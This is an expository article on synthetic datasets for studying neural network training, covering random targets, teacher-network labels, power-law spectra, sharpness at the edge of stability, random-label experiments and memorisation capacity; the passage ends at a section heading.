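# Synthetic Datasets for Studying Neural Network Training: Random Targets, Teacher Labels, Power-Law Spectra and Trained Teachers

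## How training is measured and why researchers build their own data

A synthetic dataset is a set of training examples that researchers generate by a specified procedure rather than collect from the world. Networks in everyday use train on photographs, recordings and text, and nobody can write down the process that produced those. With a synthetic dataset, researchers know how the inputs arose and how the labels, or correct answers, depend on them, and they can change one part of the procedure and train again. The practice came largely from statistical physics. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) describes a line of work in which physicists drew every entry of every input at random and either drew the labels at random too or computed them with a fixed random function.

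Two other designs add some of the structure of real data. One rescales random numbers so that a few directions dominate the rest. The other takes its labels, and sometimes its inputs, from a network already trained on real images or text. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) used all four designs to study how the curvature of the training loss changes as a network trains, and explained how to build each one.

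### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where the input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and θ stands for the weights, which training adjusts. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and, in most networks, then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network without the nonlinear function is called a linear network. With three layers, it computes f(x) = W₃W₂W₁x. The product of the three matrices is itself a single matrix, so the extra layers don't widen the range of functions the network can compute, but they change how it trains because the output now depends on products of weights.

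Training uses P examples, each an input xᵢ paired with a target yᵢ, the output that the network ought to give. In a classification task the target is a label, usually coded as a 1 in the position of the right class and 0 everywhere else. A loss function then measures how far the outputs lie from the targets. Mean squared error is

L(θ) = (1/2P) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖².

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, then averages −log p over the examples, where p is the probability of the correct class. Mean squared error is zero once the outputs equal the targets, but cross-entropy always stays above zero. Even when every example is classified correctly, scaling up the outputs lowers it slightly further.

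Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where the gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss in each weight and the learning rate η (also called the step size) sets how far the weights move. In full-batch training every step uses the whole dataset, so chance plays no part once the starting weights are in place. Practitioners nearly always use stochastic gradient descent instead, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random portion of the data, a mini-batch. One-pass training is a variant in which every step uses fresh examples and then discards them. It suits synthetic data particularly well, since a recipe supplies as many fresh examples as anyone wants. To check whether the network has picked up something beyond its training examples, researchers compute its test error, the average loss on examples that they kept out of training.

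### Curvature and the 2/η threshold

How large can η be? The answer comes from the simplest loss there is, a parabola in a single weight w:

L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)².

Here w* is the minimum and λ is the curvature, the second derivative. The slope at w is λ(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent gives

wₜ₊₁ − w* = (1 − ηλ)(wₜ − w*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its original value. If ηλ is below 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. If ηλ is above 2, meaning λ > 2/η, the factor is less than −1, so the weight overshoots by more at every step and gradient descent diverges.

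*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two weights in which only the steepest direction determines whether the learning rate is safe. The curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the errors by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. The error in the shallow direction shrinks slightly faster than before, but the error in the steep direction grows by a fifth at every step, and training diverges.

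For a real network, λ is replaced by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the curvature acts separately, as in the two-weight example, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. (Other papers use the word for quantities related to how well a network does on new data, but here it means only this eigenvalue.) Even a small network has too many weights to write out the full Hessian, so Kalra, He and Barkeshli measured sharpness by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. About 20 multiplications were typically enough.

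A network's loss is not a parabola, and its Hessian changes as the weights move. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues showed that the sharpness usually does not stay below 2/η throughout successful training, although textbook analysis suggested that it would. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under mean squared error with a very small learning rate, 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run and never reached the threshold of 600. This rise is called progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01 the sharpness rose to the threshold of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the analysis of a parabola predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The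 loss kept falling over long stretches, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. The team named this regime the edge of stability.

They also cut the learning rate partway through training, from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new threshold, which is good evidence that the learning rate had been limiting it. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness tends to drop at the end of training, when the network's predictions are so confident that the loss flattens out. Wu and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that trained networks had a sharpness near 2/η, and Jastrzębski and colleagues had more or less conjectured the whole pattern in 2020 from experiments with mini-batches.

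Researchers now understand fairly well why the sharpness stops at 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on an argument that Damian and others published a year earlier. When the weights swing with amplitude a along the steepest direction, expanding the loss to third order, rather than the usual second, adds to the gradient a term proportional to a² times the gradient of the sharpness. A step against the gradient therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and this correction is stronger when the swings are larger.

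Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, comes at the threshold from bookkeeping. Write dₖ for the displacement at step k and cₖ for a weighted average of the curvature along it. For any smooth loss, over K steps,

Σₖ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − cₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K),

where L₀ and L_K are the losses at the start and the end. The right-hand side cannot exceed a fixed amount, because the loss has a floor. If the weights keep moving, so that the sum of ‖dₖ‖² grows and grows, the average of cₖ has to approach 2/η. The condition matters, though. At a tiny learning rate the sum of ‖dₖ‖² comes to roughly η(L₀ − L_K), and the identity then holds whatever the curvature is. So the argument locates the threshold for a run that stays restless, but does not say why the sharpness should climb in the first place.

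That question has no settled answer. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list proofs of progressive sharpening for deep linear networks and note that a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks is still missing. The data must play some part, because in the 2021 experiments sharpening was weaker when the task was easy, as well as in wide or shallow networks. Sharpening also does not always occur. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same networks with ten optimisers over a wide range of learning rates, and sharpness fell at the low end of that range. Away from the edge of stability, the curves for different optimisers nearly coincided once the learning rates were put on a common scale, and Lee and Lee conclude that sharpening depends on the problem rather than the optimiser. However,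 every run used CIFAR-10, so the experiment does not show how much of that dependence is due to the images.

Most of this evidence comes from full-batch training of small networks. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that full-batch sharpness can be misleading when training uses mini-batches, and that curvature along the noisy update direction is the better guide. Network size is less of a concern than it was. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) replaced the Hessian with a quantity that takes less compute to calculate, 2 divided by the smallest learning rate that would raise the loss at the next step. They found progressive sharpening in the saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

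### Covariance, singular values and power laws

To see how data get into the curvature, collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the targets as the columns of a matrix Y, and train a linear network with a single layer W under mean squared error. The gradient is

(1/P)(W XXᵀ − YXᵀ).

Only two summaries of the dataset appear in it. XXᵀ is the input covariance, which measures how much the input entries vary, individually and together. YXᵀ is the input-output covariance, which measures how the targets vary with the inputs. (Strictly, a covariance also requires mean-zero inputs and division by P.) Two datasets with the same P and the same two matrices give the same training run, even if their individual examples differ. The sharpness of this model is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ divided by P, which stays constant during training.

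A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and its gradient still depends on the data only through XXᵀ and YXᵀ. But each layer's gradient now depends on the other layer's weights, as does the Hessian, so the sharpness can change during training. The loss is also no longer convex, meaning that its surface is not a single bowl. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reviews how much adding the second layer changes the course of learning. In a ReLU network, XXᵀ and YXᵀ are not enough to determine the gradient, because which units output zero depends on each individual input.

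The singular value decomposition writes any matrix X as USVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of V, and S has non-negative singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When X is the input data, each singular value measures how much of the data lies along the matching column of U. Since XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ, up to rows and columns of zeros, the eigenvalues of the input covariance are the squares of the singular values. The input-output covariance YXᵀ can be decomposed in the same way. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) points out that when the input covariance is the identity matrix, YXᵀ contains everything about the dataset that a linear network's training can use, and its singular values and directions are the natural coordinates for the mathematics.

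The spectrum is the ordered list of singular values or eigenvalues. In a flat spectrum the values are similar in size, so no direction stands out. Independent Gaussian inputs have a flat spectrum, although in a finite sample the values spread over a band whose width depends on the ratio of input dimensions to examples. A power-law spectrum falls off as sₖ ∝ k⁻ᴮ, which is a straight line of slope −B on log-log axes. With B = 1, the tenth singular value is a tenth of the largest singular value, and the tenth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue.

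A spectrum like this slows the single-layer network's training along directions with small eigenvalues, because the learning rate cannot exceed 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue of XXᵀ/P. Even at that limit, each step multiplies the error along the tenth direction by 0.98, so halving it takes about 34 steps. Along the hundredth direction, halving takes nearly 3,500. Such spectra are common in real data. Simon and Kunin's team cite power laws in many classes of images and sounds, and a similar pattern in text called Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency follows a power law in its rank.

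### One property at a time

Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. A researcher can write down all of these exactly except the data, which come from an unknown distribution. Goldt and colleagues describe the joint distribution of inputs and labels for datasets like CIFAR-10 as inaccessible. Researchers therefore cannot compute the expected test error from first principles, or draw another sample from the same source with a single feature changed.

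Suppose sharpness behaves differently on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 numbers, while each MNIST input has 784. The region that the images occupy within that space also has fewer dimensions for MNIST, roughly 14 compared with 35 for CIFAR-10, according to estimates quoted by Goldt's team. The spectra differ too, and digits are easier to tell apart than cats and dogs. Any of these differences could be the cause. Researchers can change some properties of real data separately. For example, shuffling the labels breaks their link to the images without changing the images. The spectrum is harder to change in isolation, because rescaling the singular values of a set of photographs changes the photographs, and with them the relation between image and label.

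The synthetic designs avoid this by starting from noise. Kalra, He and Barkeshli begin each input as a list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In the random dataset, the targets are drawn the same way. In the teacher-student dataset, the targets are the outputs of a teacher, a second network with fixed random weights, and the network being trained is the student. To make the power-law dataset, they take a random dataset and compute the singular value decompositions of its input and target matrices separately. They multiply the kth singular value of each matrix by A·k⁻ᴮ, using different constants A and B for inputs and targets, then multiply the factors back together. The generative-teacher dataset also uses noise as inputs, but its teacher is first trained on real images. Other researchers use a trained network to generate the inputs as well as the targets, or to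 generate whole passages of text.

| Design | Input spectrum | Source of labels | Are new examples predictable? | Is an exact solution known? | What comes from real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dataset | Flat | Gaussian noise, independent of the inputs | No | No | Nothing |
| Teacher-student dataset | Flat | A network with fixed random weights | Yes | Yes, the teacher's weights, if the student has the same architecture | Nothing |
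| Power-law dataset | Falls as k⁻ᴮ | Gaussian noise, with its own singular values rescaled | No | No | At most the shape and exponent of the spectrum |
| Generative-teacher dataset | Flat if the inputs are noise; otherwise set by the trained network | A network trained on real data | Yes, up to chance where the teacher samples its output | Yes, the teacher's weights, if the student has the same architecture | The teacher's weights |

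In the table, an "exact solution" is a setting of the student's weights that can be specified before training and that reproduces the source of the labels. A task with such a setting is realisable. A large enough student can also memorise pure noise, but no one can write down those weights beforehand. In the power-law dataset, Y is as unpredictable from X as it is in the random dataset, because rescaling X and Y separately creates no link between them.

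The rows are most useful when compared in pairs. Random and teacher-student datasets have the same inputs but get their labels from different sources. Random and power-law datasets differ only in their spectra, and when the target constants are A = 1 and B = 0, only the input spectra differ. A teacher-student dataset becomes a generative-teacher dataset when the teacher trains on real images before labeling.

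## Targets drawn independently of the inputs

In the random dataset, inputs x and targets y are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, N(0, I). To compare this dataset with photographs, Kalra and colleagues generated 5,000 pairs, each with a single number as its target.

A similar design keeps real images but randomizes their labels, either by shuffling them among the images or by drawing a new label for each image. Another keeps the labels and replaces the images with Gaussian noise. This also makes inputs and targets independent, but it removes the structure of the inputs.

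### Random labels on real images

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after giving every image a random label. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, fitted all of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again fitted all of its training images and reached 85.75% test accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The team did not retune any training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

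The networks also fitted Gaussian noise images, and the loss began to fall sooner on those than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label.

These results challenged learning theory, which explained a small gap between training and test error by limits on what a network can fit. One standard measure of those limits, Rademacher complexity, is the average agreement that a class of functions can reach with random labels of +1 and −1. If a network can fit any labels, this measure is close to its maximum of 1 and gives no useful guarantee about the gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it does not help to consider only the functions that gradient descent reaches. If those functions formed a simple class in this sense,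 the training error on random labels would have been high, but it was not. The runs that reached 85.75% and 9.78% used the same architecture and training procedure, so any explanation of the difference has to involve the data.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks fit real data the same way they fit noise. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. When the inputs were noise, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance if all the examples were equally hard. With random labels on real images, error rates varied more than chance would explain, but less than with real data. This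 suggests that the network was still using patterns that the images share, although those patterns could not help it predict the labels.

The time needed to fit the training set also grew much faster with the number of examples when the inputs were noise than when they were real photographs. The network has to fit each new noise image from scratch, whereas a new photograph often repeats a pattern it has already learned. Training on photographs with random labels is therefore a different experiment from training on the fully random dataset, even though test accuracy stays at chance in both.

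### Correlation in a finite sample

Kalra and colleagues remark that the random dataset has no correlation between inputs and outputs. This is true of the distribution, since the average of y times any entry of x is zero over infinitely many pairs, but a finite sample has small correlations by chance. With 5,000 examples and 3,072 entries per input, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the sample correlation between the target and any one entry is typically about 1/√5000, or 0.014. A linear fit can use all 3,072 of these small correlations together.

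Some geometry shows how much the fit gains. Write the 5,000 targets as one vector in a space of 5,000 dimensions. Each of the 3,072 input entries also gives a vector of 5,000 numbers, one per example. A linear model can only output combinations of those 3,072 vectors, so its outputs lie in a subspace of 3,072 dimensions. Least squares picks the point of the subspace closest to the targets, which is their projection onto it. The target vector points in a random direction that has nothing to do with the subspace, so on average the projection captures a share

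3072/5000 ≈ 0.61

of its squared length. The best linear fit therefore removes about 61% of the variance of targets that are pure noise. With 50,000 examples it would remove about 6%, and with 3,072 or fewer it would remove everything.

The fitted weights do not help predict targets for new inputs, since the best weights for that are all zero. The fitted weights have an expected squared length of 3072/(5000 − 3072 − 1), or about 1.59. On new Gaussian inputs, the model's mean squared error is this value plus the target's variance of 1, or about 2.6, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

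The accidental correlations also drive training. For a one-layer linear network that starts at W = 0, the gradient is −YXᵀ/P. In the infinite population this gradient would be zero and the weights would not change, but in this sample its length is about √(3072/5000), or 0.78. Researchers who measure training speed or sharpness on a random dataset are therefore measuring how a network fits these correlations. The overall size of the correlations depends on the ratio of input dimensions to examples, and drawing a new sample of the same size does not change it.

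### The spectrum of a Gaussian sample

The inputs have a similar problem. In the infinite population every eigenvalue of their covariance is 1, but in a finite sample the eigenvalues spread over a band. For P examples in d dimensions, with P larger than d, random matrix theory puts the singular values of X between roughly

√P − √d and √P + √d.

With P = 5,000 and d = 3,072, the singular values of X range from about 15 to about 126. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ/P, which are the curvatures of a one-layer linear network, range from about 0.05 to 3.2, a factor of 68. The network's sharpness is therefore 3.2 rather than 1, and its largest stable learning rate is about 0.63 rather than 2.

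This is still flat compared with a power law. At the largest stable learning rate, gradient descent halves the error along the slowest direction in about 23 steps, compared with nearly 3,500 along the hundredth direction of the 1/k spectrum. But the spread of the singular values depends on the sample size. With 50,000 examples, they lie between about 168 and 279, a factor of only 1.7. As the number of examples falls towards 3,072, the lower end of the range approaches zero, and some directions become extremely slow to train even though the data has no built-in structure. Two experiments on "random data" with different sample sizes can therefore have noticeably different spectra. The spectrum is worth checking because Kalra and colleagues identify its flatness as a key influence on how sharpness oscillates at the edge of stability.

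### The minimum loss on images and on noise

How much would change if the inputs were real? For at least one quantity, the answer is nothing. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, studied linear classifiers trained on random labels of +1 and −1. Their squared loss is ½(θᵀx − y)², averaged over the examples, plus a penalty on large weights, λ‖θ‖²/2. They let λ shrink to zero, which they call vanishing regularisation, and let the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/d. The minimum training loss then approaches

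½(1 − 1/α)₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A classifier whose weights are all zero has a loss of ½, so the formula gives the part of that loss which no linear fit can remove.

| Examples per dimension, α | Minimum squared loss | Share of the initial loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.63 (5,000 examples, 3,072 dimensions) | 0.19 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% |

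Gerace and colleagues proved the formula for inputs drawn from any mixture of Gaussian clouds, then tested it on MNIST, greyscale CIFAR-10, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Results for all three fell on the same curve as those for Gaussian noise. Before training the classifiers, the team multiplied each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image by a random matrix and applied a nonlinear function to the result. For Fashion-MNIST, they used a fixed set of wavelet filters instead. They transformed the images partly because the theory needs full-rank data, meaning data that vary in every direction, and some pixels in raw images never change.

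For the squared loss, the projection argument that gave 61% requires only that the targets be random and independent of the inputs, and that the d input vectors be linearly independent. The inputs need not be Gaussian, so any full-rank inputs of the same size will give the same average.

This also helps explain a result for heavy-tailed inputs. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, drew each input from a Gaussian whose variance was itself random. For some distributions of the variance, extreme values are so common that the inputs have no finite covariance. The minimum squared loss followed the same formula, but the share of training examples that the classifier got wrong depended on the input distribution, even with random labels.

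Gerace and colleagues go beyond the projection argument to cover losses other than squared error. For these losses, their proof requires a convex loss that has a unique minimum and stays the same when the output and the label both change sign. It also requires every cloud in the mixture to have the same covariance, which is surely not true of real image classes. Even so, the image features matched the Gaussian prediction under the hinge loss, which is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin. Mixing two clouds with very different covariances made the prediction fail, but the deviations were small. They also found that when the penalty λ is not negligible, the minimum depends on the covariance, so the Gaussian data used for comparison must have the same covariance as the images.

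All of these results concern the lowest loss that a linear model can reach. They do not describe how gradient descent gets there or how long it takes. The proof for inputs with a general covariance Σ makes the distinction clear. Write each input as x = Σ^½z, where z has a flat spectrum. Then

θᵀx = (Σ^½θ)ᵀz,

so training weights θ on x is the same problem as training weights θ′ = Σ^½θ on z. Every value of θ has a matching θ′, so the two problems have the same minimum. But a gradient step in θ does not match a gradient step of the same learning rate in θ′. It moves θ′ further along directions where Σ is large and less far where Σ is small. Two datasets can therefore share a minimum loss of 0.19 while one takes dozens of steps to get near it and the other takes many thousands.

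The theorems also cover only those neural networks whose weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Gerace and colleagues leave other multi-layer networks to future work. Their results are good evidence that Gaussian inputs are a fair substitute for images when studying how well a linear model can fit random labels, but not that a deep network will have the same sharpness or training curve on both kinds of input.

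### What a network learns from random labels

After the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, many researchers looked for differences between training on true labels and on random ones, such as in training time or the sharpness of the minimum. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead studied what a network learns from random labels. They concluded that the first layer learns the covariance of the inputs.

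The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights of the first layer favour no direction. Call the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix the principal axes. Now imagine a second training run in which every input's component along one principal axis has its sign flipped, and the starting weights of the first layer are flipped in the same way. The labels and all other weights stay the same.

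A unit in the first layer responds only to w·x, where w is its list of weights. Flipping both w and x leaves this product unchanged, so the rest of the network computes the same output. The gradient for w is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is flipped too. After every step, the first-layer weights in the second run are therefore mirror images of those in the first.

The mirrored run was also exactly as likely as the original, because flipping a Gaussian distribution along a principal axis leaves it unchanged, and the labels were independent of the inputs both before and after the flip. The flip therefore can't change the distribution of the trained weights. But flipping one axis reverses the sign of the average product of a weight vector's components along that axis and any other, so this average must be zero. The components are thus uncorrelated, and the covariance of the trained weights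 has the same principal axes as the covariance of the inputs.

This holds for any learning rate, any number of classes and any choice of later layers. It generally fails with true labels, because mirrored inputs would have a different relation to their labels. It also holds for the fully random dataset, but there the covariance is the identity, so every direction is a principal axis and the average over many runs favours none of them. Alignment is informative only when the inputs have structure, as when researchers put random labels on photographs.

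Photographs are not Gaussian, so Maennel and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10. They compared the first-layer filters of a convolutional network, which processes an image in small patches, with the principal axes of 3 × 3 patches of the images. Throughout training, the filters stayed much closer to those axes than to a random set of axes. The same was true with real labels, probably because such a small patch contains almost no information about the class of the whole image. The theorem does not determine how much the weights vary along each axis. In the experiments, this variation increased with the variance of the inputs along the axis, except among the axes with the largest input variance, where it decreased.

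Training a network on random labels can speed up its later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then replaced its output layer and trained it on 25,000 images it had not seen. The network learned the new set faster than one that started from random weights, whether the new labels were real or random.

Training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge the weights, which changes how far each step effectively moves the network, so the advantage could have come from weight size alone. To rule this out, the team shrank every layer's weights back to the overall size they had before training, and the advantage remained. They did not rescale ResNet18, another network in the study, because its shortcut connections make it hard to do so without changing its predictions. This weakens part of the evidence, since ResNet18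 was the only network that benefited in one of their two large sets of ImageNet experiments.

The best evidence that alignment causes the speed-up comes from a much smaller network. Maennel and colleagues replaced its trained filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave almost the same advantage, so the covariance alone accounted for nearly all of it. They then calculated starting filters for another small network directly from the images, one layer at a time, without training on random labels. With three layers prepared this way, test accuracy after 100 steps was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary start. After 1,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 56% against 53%.

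Training on random labels can also do harm. When VGG16 was first trained on 50 random classes rather than 5, with slightly larger starting weights and a shorter first stage, it learned the second set of images more slowly than a fresh network did. Many ReLU units in its later layers had become so specialised that they output zero on almost every new image. A unit that always outputs zero has a zero gradient, so it cannot recover. Widening the final hidden layer of a smaller network from 64 units to 1,024 reduced the problem. The early layers seem to learn properties of the inputs that are useful again later, while the later layers seem to fit the particular labels. Even when the first stage sped up later training, VGG16 ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than a network trained from scratch.

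### Random targets as a test of trainability and memory

Random targets contain no rule to discover, so a network can lower its training error only by memorising the examples. Researchers use such targets to test for loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks trained on one task after another to become worse at fitting new ones. They repeatedly assign new random labels to the same images and check whether the network can fit each new set of labels as well as it fitted the first. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes this as the most studied test in the field, and adds a version for text in which a network memorises arbitrary pairs of sequences. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) also uses a test that scrambles the pixels and keeps the labels, which separates difficulty with new inputs from difficulty with new targets.

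*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) uses random targets without training on them. At any point in training, the method generates images of randomly placed coloured shapes, draws a label for each one from the network's predicted probabilities, and calculates the gradient of the loss on these images. A gradient step with a tiny learning rate ε lowers the loss by about ε times the squared length of the gradient, so a longer gradient means the network could fit more random labels in one step. Cheng proved that the average squared length sets a lower limit on how many different behaviours the network can reach from its current weights.

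In practice, the measure predicts little. Cheng trained one network on 3,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two ImageNet classes. After controlling for a task's position in the sequence, the measure had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy on the next ten tasks, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance. This was still the best of the measures compared; the distance of the weights from their starting values reached 0.07. There may also be a limit to how much any single measure can predict. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs cases in which several popular measures fail to predict whether a network can still train. It stresses that this ability depends on the task, so a network that struggles with random labels may still learn real ones.

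Random data give a more reliable measure of memory, because their information content is known exactly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of random tokens, the units of text that such models read and write. If each of S tokens is equally likely to be any of V possibilities, the sequence contains S log₂V bits, and nobody can compress it further without having stored something about it. A trained model that gives the sequence probability p can encode it in −log₂p bits. The difference between the two numbers is the amount the model has memorised. As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

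GPT-style models had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits rather than 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity. Measured capacity also depends on the network and its training schedule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels on another family of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and obtained 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements in which models stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

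A model can learn the distribution of random data even when there is no other general pattern to learn. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the rest of a language model fixed. Each random sequence contained 704 bits. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text, needed 1,068 bits to encode one. Training the adapter on the largest dataset reduced this to about 840 bits for random sequences that the model had never seen. The adapter had learned the overall distribution of random tokens, but no training sequence took fewer than 704 bits to encode. Counting every fall in the training loss as memorisation would therefore have overstated how much the adapter memorised.

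Training on noise can also make a network better at memorising noise. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on random binary sequences needed fewer and fewer presentations to memorise new ones, and that large models could memorise a new sequence after a single presentation. This is the reverse of loss of plasticity. One difference between the experiments is that the relabelling tests assign new labels to the same images, so the network has to overwrite what it stored, while the new binary sequences do not contradict the old ones. Results about fitting random targets may therefore depend on whether the inputs change along with the targets.

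### Why the design cannot measure generalisation

On a random dataset, no network can be expected to predict new examples better than one that ignores the input. With random class labels, all networks score at chance, whatever their architecture, optimiser or learning rate. With Gaussian targets, training increases the expected test error. For a linear network that starts with zero weights, this error is lowest before the first step and grows with the squared length of the weights. Random datasets therefore cannot show why one trained network predicts better than another, or whether training at the edge of stability improves prediction.

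A network that fits random targets easily may not do well elsewhere. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes trainability, the ability to lower the error on current data, from generalisability, the ability to do well on unseen variations, and notes that the relation between them remains unsettled. In the VGG16 experiments, for example, the network trained faster after first fitting random labels but predicted less well.

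The fully random dataset also lacks the easy and hard examples that Arpit and colleagues found in real data, so it cannot be used to study how a network moves from learning common patterns to learning exceptions. If a fixed network computes the labels instead, the student network has a rule it can learn.

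## Labels from a teacher network with random weights

For the teacher-student dataset, Kalra and colleagues keep the Gaussian inputs of the random dataset but take each target from a fixed teacher network, y = f(x; θ₀). They draw the teacher's weights θ₀ independently of the student's starting weights, but from the same distribution. Before training, the student's expected squared error is therefore twice that of a network that always outputs zero.

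The design goes back to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's 1989 paper *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*. Storage capacity is the number of arbitrary labels a network can fit. With labels from a teacher, physicists could also ask how many examples a network needs to recover the teacher's rule.

The task is realisable, and researchers can generate unlimited fresh examples to estimate the error on new inputs as precisely as they need. They can also compare the trained student with the teacher unit by unit.

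Comparing a student's weights with its teacher's takes some care, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) lists further possibilities for a student with more hidden units than its teacher. Several student units can share one teacher unit's incoming weights, provided that their outgoing weights add up to that unit's, and spare units can cancel one another. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a ReLU unit can also be replaced by one with the signs of its incoming weights reversed, if other units supply the linear term z.

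The plain distance between θ and θ₀ is therefore almost meaningless. Martinelli and colleagues instead train several wide students on the same teacher and keep only the hidden units that recur across them. They built 150 deliberately difficult teachers and recovered the weights of 118, using students four times as wide as the teacher.

### A linear teacher

The simplest teacher is a single vector w*, with labels y = w*ᵀx, and the simplest student has the same form. For inputs from N(0, I), the loss over the whole population is

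L(w) = ½‖w − w*‖².

The curvature is 1 in every direction, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the teacher by 1 − η and the loss by (1 − η)². At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the loss by 0.81, so about 1.5% of the loss is left after 20 steps. At η = 1, the student reaches the teacher in one step.

Training on a fixed dataset is slower. With 5,000 examples of 3,072 numbers each, the curvatures range from about 0.05 to 3.2, as they did for the random dataset. Averaged over that range, about 16% of the error on new inputs remains after the same 20 steps, mostly along directions in which the sample happens to vary little. More training removes this remaining error, because w* is the only vector that fits all 5,000 labels. When the targets were pure noise, more training increased the expected error on new inputs.

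If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, training cannot remove all of the error. A student whose weights start at zero can only learn the part of w* that lies in the span of its training inputs. With 1,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, that part averages about a third of w*'s squared length, so about two thirds of the initial error remains however long training lasts.

### Overlaps and their equations

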